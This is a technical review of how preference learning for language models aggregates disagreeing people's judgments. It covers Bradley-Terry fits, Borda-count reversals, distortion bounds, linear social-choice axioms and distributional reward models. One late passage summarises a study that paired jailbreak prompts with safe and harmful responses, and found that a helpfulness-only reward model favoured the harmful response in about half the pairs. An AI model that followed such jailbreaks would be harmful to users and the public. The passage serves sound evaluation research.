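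An experiment on taxes by Ballard-Rosa and coauthors, in which 2,000 people each compared eight pairs of tax plans, provides better support for the method. Some respondents had separately stated their ideal tax rates, which the network never saw. Among the 401 who gave ideal rates for both the lowest and the highest incomes, the gap between the two rates correlated at 0.43 with the gap the network inferred. This suggests that the network recovers real differences between people, though far from perfectly.

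The remaining experiment, by Graham and Svolik, shows why the intensity of preferences can matter more than how many people hold them. About 1,600 Americans chose between candidates, some of whom had proposed or done something undemocratic. Graham and Svolik concluded that only 11.7% of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. Acharya and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of respondents view any of the seven undemocratic actions favorably, so almost everyone agrees on the direction of the preference. But they also estimate that 40% of liberals and 88% of conservatives would accept a candidate who prosecutes journalists to get one from their own party. Counting the people who dislike the prosecution of journalists would therefore badly overstate how many votes a candidate loses over it.

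## An electric-car survey: Bradley-Terry rankings and average reward

Ranking options by average reward requires a number for how much each type of person cares, which surveys seldom collect. Shirali and colleagues inferred such numbers from Pew Research Center polls. In their main example, 5,101 people said how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. The possible answers were A (very likely), B (somewhat likely), C (not too likely) and D (not at all likely). By their estimates, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs would rank C first, while average reward ranks D first.

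### Turning answers into rewards

Pew asked people to pick one answer, not to compare answers in pairs or say how strongly they felt. Shirali and colleagues divided the respondents by political leaning into Democrats (48%), Republicans (45%) and everyone else (7%), and assumed that each group follows a multinomial logit. If a share $s_i^{(h)}$ of group $h$ picks answer $i$, the group's reward for that answer is

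$$r_i^{(h)}=\log s_i^{(h)}+\text{constant}$$

For instance, if 68% of a group pick D and 25% pick C, D's reward is higher than C's by log(68/25), or 1.0. The same assumption can be used to estimate the results of pairwise comparisons that nobody made. It implies that this group would prefer D to C 73% of the time.

This assumes a lot. It treats disagreement within a party as noise around one shared opinion, so a Republican who firmly wants an electric car counts as a random deviation from a group that mostly doesn't want one. It also treats near-unanimity as strong feeling, although people can agree about something they hardly care about. The answers describe people's own plans, so it is a stretch to say that anyone "prefers" one answer to another.

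Averaging logarithms ranks the answers by the geometric mean of their shares, weighted by group size. An answer that one large group almost never gives therefore gets a low average reward, however popular it is in other groups.

### Why C leads one ranking and D the other

C ranked second or third in each of the three groups. D ranked first among Republicans and second among people with no leaning. The hypothetical shares below, for two groups of equal size, produce the same reversal.

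| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 37% | 39.6% | −2.45 |
| B | 5% | 36% | 48.6% | −2.01 |
| C | 25% | 19% | 56.9% | −1.52 |
| D | 68% | 8% | 54.8% | −1.46 |

D wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the other answers, including 51% of those with C. But C has the higher Borda count because it beats A and B by wider margins. Group 1 prefers C to A 93% of the time and D to A 97% of the time, so its stronger preference for D can add only four points. Group 2 prefers C to A 34% of the time but D to A only 18% of the time. Group 1's enthusiasm for D slightly outweighs group 2's dislike of it in average reward, but has little effect on win rates.

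The choice of groups also affects the result. If an analyst treated all these people as one group, C and D would have shares of 22% and 38%, and D's lead in reward would be 0.55 instead of 0.07. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained policy would give D more than 200 times as often as C, instead of about twice as often.

### Changing which answers people compare

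If a researcher draws both options in each pair independently, picking option $j$ with probability $q_j$, the order of the Bradley-Terry scores follows a weighted Borda count:

$$B_i=\sum_j q_j\,P(i\succ j)$$

Shirali and colleagues computed this count for the electric-car question with even sampling and again after moving 20% of the sampling probability from some answers to others. This shift removed C from first place. In the invented example, the winner changes if A's share of the sample falls from 25% to 2% and D's rises by the same amount. C outperforms D by the most when each is compared with A, so C loses its lead when A rarely appears.

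Sometimes a much smaller change is enough. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types value three responses as follows.

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and responses 1 and 2 are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first. The top response changes at about 3.7%, even though response 3 is nobody's favorite.

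To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions with at least three options from 19 Pew surveys. They checked whether any sampling probabilities, however uneven, would change each question's Borda order. The order could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change for 136 (9%). For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough to change the order.

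For the other 80%, the order stays the same however the answers are sampled. This happens when each answer does at least as well against every opponent as the answers ranked below it, which is always true in a population with one shared set of Bradley-Terry scores.

Borda count and average reward agreed on most of the questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest that this is because the political groups often gave similar answers. Apart from the electric-car question, all the disagreements they illustrate are about Joe Biden or Kamala Harris, on whom the parties were sharply divided. But the survey method may understate disagreement because it treats all differences within a party as noise.

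### Large and small reversals

A change in the ranking may have little effect on the trained policy. In the earlier example of three summaries, the medium one narrowly wins the Borda count despite having the lowest average reward. With a penalty weight of 1 and a uniform reference policy, a policy trained with DPO would write medium summaries 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for one trained on average reward. The DPO policy's average reward is only 2% lower than the other policy's, although a smaller penalty weight would widen the difference.

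A small change in the values would also remove the reversal. If the third type of reader valued the medium summary at 0.95 instead of 1, medium would lose the Borda count and the two orders would match.

How consistently people answer can also change the order. With even sampling and a temperature of 1, response 1 in the table above leads response 2 on the Borda count by 52.4% to 50.7%. When Shirali and colleagues raise the temperature to 2, which halves every reward gap relative to the noise, response 2 leads by 52.2% to 51.3%. The average rewards do not change.

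This example changes the data as well as the model, since people at the higher temperature give different answers. If an analyst kept the original answers and only assumed a higher temperature when fitting the scores, every score would double and the order would stay the same.

Some reversals affect people much more. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, all users value one response at 0.5. 90% of them value a second response at 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The offensive response has an average reward of −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative, yet it wins 56% of the comparisons. Lowering the minority's value from −10 to −1,000 would barely change this win rate, because these users already reject the response almost every time.

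*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a formula for this loss of intensity. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry fit then points in the same direction as an average of people's preferences, weighted by the average variance of each person's answers. On a single pair, the variance is 0.25 for someone who answers at random, 0.20 for someone with a utility gap of 1 and 0.02 for a gap of 4.

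Under the assumptions that Aouad and colleagues make, people with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit. Doubling the strength of their preferences roughly halves their weight, so their influence levels off. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the fit ignores these people.

### Two populations with the same answers

No better way of fitting anonymous pairs can solve this problem in general. Suppose that in one population, 32.4% of people value response $a$ at 4 more than response $b$, and the other 67.6% value $b$ at 1 more than $a$. Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that a random person chooses $a$ is

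$$0.324\,\sigma(4)+0.676\,\sigma(-1)=0.318+0.182=0.5$$

On average, people value $a$ 0.62 more than $b$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives a second population in which the comparisons again split evenly, but $b$ has the higher average reward by 0.62. As in the earlier proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, any method that uses only one comparison per anonymous person must be wrong about at least one population.

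That proof assumed that people never make mistakes. Here the noise in each person's answers carries information about how strongly they hold their preferences, and the analyst knows exactly how the noise works, but pooling different people's answers destroys that information.

Shirali and colleagues prove the same result for any number of responses and any continuous link function. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100, then add enough indifferent people that the original ones make up only 1% of the total, the average rewards stay the same but every win rate is within half a percentage point of 50%. Larger multiples, with proportionally more indifferent people, bring the win rates as close to 50% as we like. Win rates near 50% are therefore compatible with every possible order of average rewards.

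Pairwise comparisons don't determine what share of people like each option best either, but they limit it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, work out which shares are compatible with the pairwise data. For example, if everyone has a consistent ranking and 40% prefer A to B, no more than 40% can like A best.

One solution is to assume that people's deviations from the average are symmetric, as Aouad and colleagues do. For any pair of options, a person's utility gap is then as likely to be above the average gap by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Under this assumption, the option that wins more than half of the comparisons also has the higher average utility. Mixed logit models with normally distributed preferences satisfy this condition.

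Their sign estimator therefore fits scores to agree with as many individual comparisons as possible, without using the logistic formula. It resembles Yan and Yoo's semiparametric method for rankings, and its error also falls with the cube root of the sample size. In a test with simulated users based on real people, it disagreed with the average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, although the test did not assume symmetry.

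The estimator recovers the order of average utilities but not the size of the gaps, and it can fail if the symmetry assumption is wrong. In the summary example, two types prefer medium to short by 1 and the third prefers short to medium by 3. These differences aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator would rank medium first, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

### What information about annotators adds

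Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can do better by recording which comparisons came from the same person. Two comparisons per person are enough to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap between two responses and $V$ for its variance across people. The chance of choosing the first response is then approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

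Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The second term corrects for the curve's flattening. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people, ordinary DPO favored compromise responses in the middle, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward.

The correction is only an approximation, and it can't distinguish the two populations above. If each person judges the same pair twice with independent errors, 36% of people choose $a$ both times in either population. This exceeds the 25% expected from coin flips, so the developer learns that people disagree, but not which side cares more. A third answer would help, because 32% would choose $a$ all three times in the first population and 26% in the second. But people may remember their earlier answers, which would make their errors dependent.

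A more demanding approach has one person of each type judge every pair and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. If the types are equally common and follow the Bradley-Terry model, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } i)}{P(\text{all choose } j)}=\prod_h e^{\,r_i^{(h)}-r_j^{(h)}}=\exp\Big(\sum_h \big(r_i^{(h)}-r_j^{(h)}\big)\Big)$$

The exponent is the average reward gap multiplied by the number of types, so unanimous answers are enough to calculate the average gap exactly. The medium summary's reward minus the short summary's is 1, −3 and 1 for the three types, which adds up to −1. The types agree only 9.4% of the time, but when they do, they choose short 73% of the time. Short also has the higher average reward, although the pooled comparisons rank medium above it.

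This method wastes most of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, the waste is unavoidable for any loss function that trains a policy directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy. A developer can avoid it by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards, but this requires training and storing several models.

They tested the unanimity method on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. They took prompts and responses from a public Anthropic data set and simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on ordinary anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

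The gains are modest. Both methods trained on the same number of labels, but the unanimous labels required many more answers, because the simulated users answered repeatedly for each pair until all three agreed.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues use a method's distortion to measure how much average utility it can lose. For a given population, they divide the average utility of the best available policy by that of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can deliver as little as half of the achievable average utility.

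Their results assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same scale $s$, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. They consider one prompt at a time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$d(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

For large $s$, this is about $s/2$. At a scale of 4.6, where people choose the worst possible response over the best only 1% of the time, it is 2.34.

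The bound comes from a population like the two above. Suppose the scale is 4.6 and 18.7% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.187, 2.3 times the 0.081 of each other response. This ratio approaches $d(s)$ as the majority's 0.1 shrinks toward zero.

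The table gives the bounds for three training methods. Nash learning trains a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time on average. In the last column, the policy may move only a limited distance from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence.

| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $d(s)$ | $d(s)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $s$ for large $s$, at most $d(s)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |

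Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee. Without a limit, the upper bound on distortion for RLHF and DPO is 5.5 at a scale of 4.6. These bounds assume that researchers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If the choice of one response can depend on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any scale.

Limiting the policy makes RLHF worse because the model may have to choose between two responses that people rarely compared with each other. The following numbers come from a construction by Gölz and colleagues, adapted to a scale of 4.6.

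| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose 99% of the sampled responses are c, so that a and b are nearly always compared with c. Response b wins 4.9% of these comparisons, because a small minority love it, and a wins 4.6%. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives b a higher reward than a. This would be harmless if training could choose c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c and the limit prevents a large increase, training has to choose between a and b. It picks b, which has about a fifth of a's average utility. At a scale of 10, a's average utility can be about 500 times b's in a similar example.

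This construction needs sampled responses that differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when developers draw both responses from the reference policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports that Oko and coauthors later showed that RLHF's distortion in that case grows only in proportion to the scale, if the developer caps extreme rewards before training the policy. RLHF's exponential losses thus depend heavily on how developers collect the data.

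Distortion also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which comparisons can't determine. In the summary example, the short and long summaries have 1.33 times the average reward of the medium one. Adding 4 to everyone's utility for every summary would leave all the choices the same but lower the ratio to 1.07. A single ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless zero has a clear meaning, such as the utility of a useless answer.

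Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it is not better for every population. Without a limit on the policy, it also chooses the medium summary, because medium wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with each alternative.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy can have a high average utility and still serve some groups badly. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended the guarantee of Nash learning to groups that a developer specifies in advance, such as age groups or people with a certain level of expertise. The groups can overlap. Their method gives users different policies depending on their groups, and needs only one comparison per person. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most about $d(s)$, measured against the best single policy for that group.

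This factor can't be improved in general, because group membership may reveal nothing about people's preferences. When membership does reveal preferences, the results can be much better. If all members of a group share a favorite response that the limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. For example, if half of all users want one response and half want another, any policy that treats all users the same satisfies only half of them on average, but a policy that takes into account which half a user belongs to can satisfy everyone.

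Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person and measured the distortion for six overlapping groups. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group when people always choose the option they rate higher. It also covers a test in which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue.

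| Policy | Coffees | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With coffee, serving people at random protected the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did much worse with the explanations, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

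When people never make mistakes, $d(s)$ is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee, but the losses here were modest. At a scale of 4, the group-based method had a worst-group distortion of 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the explanations, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for Nash learning. These tests were exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the ratings, partly to include groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the benefit could be smaller for groups chosen without seeing any ratings.

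## Deliberation statements: when a fitted reward overrules agreement

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, helps people who disagree find common ground by writing statements that a group might endorse. Data from its trials include 2,710 elections. In each, five people ranked four AI-written statements on one topic. These rankings make it possible to check how often a fitted reward contradicts a preference shared by all five people, or by at least three.

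### Unanimous pairs and majority pairs

Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must place that option higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the group's ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever such a ranking exists. When majorities form a cycle, no such ranking exists and the condition does not apply.

Suppose three of the five people rank the statements A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, C, D, A. Everyone prefers B to C and C to D, so Pareto optimality requires the order B, C, D among those statements. Three people prefer A to each of the others, so pairwise majority consistency requires the order A, B, C, D. The Borda count gives B 12 points, A 9, C 7 and D 2. This order is consistent with every unanimous preference but puts B above A, although three of the five people prefer A. A Bradley-Terry model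 with unrestricted scores gives the same order. Such a model always satisfies Pareto optimality when people compare all pairs equally often, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has more Borda points.

Reward models can't give responses arbitrary scores, because they compute each score from features of the text. In the simplest case the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(y)=\theta\cdot x(y)$, so training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call the study of group decisions under this restriction linear social choice. The restriction can exclude most rankings. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, any nonzero weight ranks them in ascending or descending order of that feature, so only two of the six possible rankings can occur and the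 middle response never comes first.

### Two linear rewards from the same rankings

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, sampled 500 of the elections at a time. They used a pretrained language model to turn each statement, together with its question, into 768 features. They then fitted one set of 768 weights to all 2,000 statements, first with the Bradley-Terry loss and then with a linear program of their own.

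The linear program starts from the pairs on which a majority prefers one statement and drops a few to break cycles. It requires the preferred statement in each remaining pair to have a reward at least 0.00001 higher. Often no weights can achieve this for every pair, so the program also allows a separate correction to each statement's reward. It minimizes the total size of the corrections plus a penalty for how far the weights alone fall short. With the corrections included, the reward always satisfies both conditions. But the corrections exist only for statements in the data, so a developer has to score new text with the weights alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore judged both methods by their weights.

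| Share of pairs reversed | Bradley-Terry | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| All constrained pairs | 17.5% | 1.4% |
| Unanimous pairs | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.7% | 1.7% |

The two rewards must order at least 16% of the pairs differently, although the people, rankings and features are the same. The percentages also imply that about a quarter of the constrained pairs are unanimous. In a sample with about 750 unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry would reverse about 17 of them and the linear program about 3.

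### Counting errors on the statements used for fitting

These numbers exaggerate the linear program's advantage as a way to build a reward model. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same pairs they used to fit the weights, and they report no test on other elections. We should also expect the linear program to do well on this measure because it directly minimizes a closely related quantity, whereas the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to predict how all five people answer.

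A low error on the fitted pairs is weak evidence that the weights capture what people like about a statement, because there are many weights relative to the number of reward gaps. Ordering four statements takes three gaps, so 500 elections involve 1,500 gaps, or about two for each of the 768 weights. The weights can't produce every possible set of 1,500 gaps. With 256 elections or fewer, though, they generally could, and the linear program would reverse no pairs even if everybody had ranked the statements at random.

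Nasipuri and colleagues also compressed the features into fewer dimensions, which leaves less room to fit individual elections. Most of the linear program's lead then disappeared.

| Features | All pairs, Bradley-Terry | All pairs, linear program | Unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
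| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With 150 to 500 features, Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the linear program did, probably because the linear program gives a three-to-two majority the same weight as a unanimous preference. In the Bradley-Terry loss, when two statements have equal rewards, a unanimous preference pushes those rewards apart five times as strongly as a three-to-two majority does. If the features can't fit every pair, Bradley-Terry therefore tends to reverse the pairs with close votes.

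### The objective, the features and the optimizer

The Bradley-Terry model's tendency to follow the Borda order can explain some of the reversed majorities but none of the reversed unanimous pairs. With five people and four statements, the Borda count can reverse only a three-to-two majority. In a four-to-one split, the four people together give their preferred statement a lead of at least four points, and the fifth can offset at most three.

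If the five people ranked the statements at random, the Borda count would reverse about 6% of the non-unanimous majority pairs and tie on another 10%. Even if every tie went against the majority, the total would be 16%, below the 22.7% that Nasipuri and colleagues found. The real groups agreed much more often than chance would predict, which should leave fewer close pairs for the Borda count to reverse. So the objective probably accounts for only part of the reversals.

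Having few features clearly contributes to Bradley-Terry's errors, which fall as the number of features rises. It also affects what counts as a failure, because Ge and colleagues apply pairwise majority consistency only where a linear reward can reproduce the majority's ranking. The linear program could not satisfy every constraint by the required margin without corrections, so their version of the condition may not apply to these samples as a whole.

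The third possible cause is the optimizer. Nasipuri and colleagues stopped the Bradley-Terry fit after at most 100 iterations, which may have been too few for 768 weights. They also kept every weight between −1 and 1 in both methods, which restricts Bradley-Terry much more because it needs larger reward gaps. The linear program needs a gap of only 0.00001, while Bradley-Terry needs 0.41 to match a three-to-two split on a single pair and 1.39 to match a four-to-one split. For a unanimous pair, a larger gap always improves the Bradley-Terry fit.

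Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to 250 elections with all 768 features would help separate these causes. That many features could generally produce any set of scores, so a fully converged fit with no limit on the weights would follow the Borda count within each election. If the actual fit still reversed a unanimous pair, that would suggest that the optimizer or the limit on the weights was the cause.

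### How a limit on the weights reverses a clear preference

Hollender and Kraiczy show in the November 2026 version of their paper that a limit on the weights can cause a reversal even when all the data come from one person who answers consistently. For example, three responses might have two features each: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). If the person's weights are 0.5 and 1, the responses have values of 0.5, 0 and 0.05. The person ranks them a, c, b, and a linear reward can reproduce this ranking exactly.

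The weights must now have length 1, meaning their squares add up to 1. Rescaling the person's own weights to this length gives about 0.45 and 0.89. The weights of this length that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss are about 0.998 and 0.055, and they give a, b and c rewards of 0.998, 0 and −0.094. The fitted reward ranks b above c, although the only person in the data prefers c to b.

| Comparison | Loss with the person's own weights | Loss with the fitted weights |
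|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | 1.68 | 1.34 |

Response a differs from the other two mainly in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature makes its comparisons with them much easier to predict. Responses b and c have almost the same features, so ranking them in the wrong order adds only 0.07 to the loss, compared with the person's own weights. Any weights of length 1 that rank all three responses correctly have a total loss of at least 1.49. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget, which the fit uses for common comparisons and for pairs with very different features.

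Without the limit on the weights, the fit could put every pair in the right order and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by multiplying the person's own weights by a large enough number. The same problem can arise without an explicit limit when people disagree about pairs. A large reward gap on such a pair increases the loss because it makes some of the answers very unlikely. If the disagreements cover all directions in the feature space, they restrict the size of the weights just as an explicit limit does.

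Ge and colleagues used this mechanism in 2024 to prove that the problem affects more than the Bradley-Terry loss. Their example has two groups that rank three well-separated responses in opposite orders, plus a near-copy of each response. Both groups prefer the same version of the last response, but the fitted weights reverse that order. Since the larger group's ranking is also the majority ranking, the fitted ranking violates both conditions. The proof covers every strictly convex loss and every convex loss that never falls as the error grows, provided the loss can go below its value for a tie. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say it can be corrected without changing the result.

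A reversal like this may not affect behavior much. In the example with one person, with a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the resulting policy would give response a more than 99.99% of the time, so the order of b and c hardly matters. It would matter if the model had to choose between responses like b and c.

### More flexible rewards

Limited features cause these violations, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed amount of flexibility in the reward is enough to prevent them. For polynomial rewards of any degree $d$, they construct $d(d+1)+2$ responses, each with two features, on which three voters are enough to make the fitted reward violate both conditions. This takes 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic. The number and placement of the responses ensure that only one polynomial best fits the disputed comparisons. That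 polynomial ranks two nearly identical responses in the opposite order from the one all voters agree on.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks, though only for Pareto optimality. For any width of at least two, a network with one hidden layer and a suitable limit on its parameters can reverse a unanimous preference. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

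Each of these proofs starts with a model and then constructs data on which it fails. A developer usually starts with a set of comparisons and then chooses a model. A model flexible enough to give every response in that set its own score would behave like the unrestricted Bradley-Terry model, which respects unanimity if every pair is compared equally often. The theorems rule out a guarantee for all data sets, but they don't measure how often large reward models fail on real ones.

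Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features also have a cost. They divide the KL divergence between the true win rates and a reward's predictions, which they call the excess loss, into two parts. Let $\bar p$ be the true win rate for a pair, and $\tilde p$ the average win rate over all pairs that the features can't distinguish from it. Then

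$$\text{excess loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r)\big)}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises when no single set of scores fits the win rates that remain.

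In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three, the best reward scores them equally, which gives an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the averaged win rates are all 50%. The agreement cost then falls to zero but the embedding loss rises to 0.057, so the coarser features hide the disagreement without improving the predictions.

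Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate number of features may be best. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers, adding features reduced the embedding loss and increased the agreement cost, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. But if each larger set of features includes the smaller one, as their theory assumes, adding features can't worsen the best possible fit to the same data, because the reward doesn't have to depend on them. An intermediate minimum therefore suggests that the fitting was imperfect. In the DPO tests, for instance, they kept the policy fixed and only averaged its implied rewards over responses that the features could not distinguish.

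### Evenly spread comparisons

A developer can also change which comparisons go into the fit. In the linear model, a comparison is an arrow from one response's features to the other's. Its direction determines who prefers which response, and its length determines how much the comparison affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the arrows have equal lengths and point evenly in all directions, and at least two voters have different preferences, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for comparisons that nobody made.

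The reason is that such data are distributed the same way in every direction, so for weights of a given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that voter's own. If the fitted weights went against a direction that everyone prefers, turning them toward it would reduce their angle to every voter's weights and lower the total loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

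Both requirements matter. If the feature differences are spread evenly across directions but vary in length, two voters are enough to bring back the violation. A developer can easily equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Evening out the directions is much harder, since it requires reweighting the data or collecting new comparisons. With 768 features, a realistic data set can't come close to covering every direction evenly.

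Even this ideal data doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the reward should satisfy it. Suppose 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another. The condition requires the reward to follow the first group entirely, then switch to the second as soon as the first falls below half. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise. In the earlier five-person election, for example, three people rank statement A first and the other two rank it last, while everybody ranks B first or second. B seems the better choice for a statement meant to express common ground. Many of the reversed majorities in the deliberation data could be compromises of this kind, but a reversed unanimous preference is much harder to defend.

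### Training on majorities instead of votes

Ge and colleagues also tried replacing individual votes with majorities, so that the loss penalizes a reward only for ranking a pair against the majority. This restores pairwise majority consistency for nearly any loss that doesn't fall as the error grows. But they prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must violate Pareto optimality on some data, because a unanimous preference and a narrow one have the same direction. Nasipuri and colleagues' linear program also uses only the direction of each majority, so the result applies to its weights when a developer drops the corrections.

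To satisfy both conditions, Ge and colleagues propose a rule based on Copeland scores, which count how many head-to-head contests an option wins. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the options that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest score. For 2,000 statements, this could mean solving about two million small linear programs. The rule also assumes that each voter's ranking matches some linear reward. If that is false, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, and the rule then produces no ranking.

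These methods determine the order of the responses but barely constrain the gaps between their rewards, which also shape the trained policy. The linear program requires a gap of only 0.00001. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, that would make the preferred statement only 0.01% more likely than the other. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would widen the gaps, but their relative sizes would still not depend on whether three people or five preferred a statement. In a Bradley-Terry fit, larger majorities push the rewards further apart. Nasipuri and colleagues did not train a language model on either reward, so their results don't show how much the 16-point difference in reversed pairs would change what a model writes.

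## Shared annotations: one reward, a distribution of scores or a mixture

A reward model that gives each response a single number can't distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of the annotators love and the other half reject. Some researchers preserve this difference by fitting a distribution of scores to each response. Others fit a mixture, which scores every response separately for each type of annotator. Both methods can use the same labels as an ordinary reward model.

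### Two instructions in one data set

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested score distributions on a public Anthropic data set in which annotators had compared pairs of chatbot responses. The annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest response for some pairs and the less harmful one for others. A reward model trained on all the pairs doesn't receive the instruction as input, although the instruction affects which response the annotator chooses. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. Another example is the annotator's identity.

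In the original data, the prompts usually revealed which instruction applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness set tried to provoke harmful behavior. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. The resulting data is a good test of whether a method can detect disagreement, but it doesn't measure how common disagreement is.

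They then took 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs. One trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 4%, but was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. One trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in 25%.

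### A mean and a spread for each response

The distributional model gives each response $a$ a mean score $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$. For each comparison, it draws a score for each response from a normal distribution, and the higher score wins:

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations together to make the observed answers as likely as possible. A second version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that people either love or hate.

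To measure disagreement across a data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)+\mathrm{E}[\sigma_a^2]}$$

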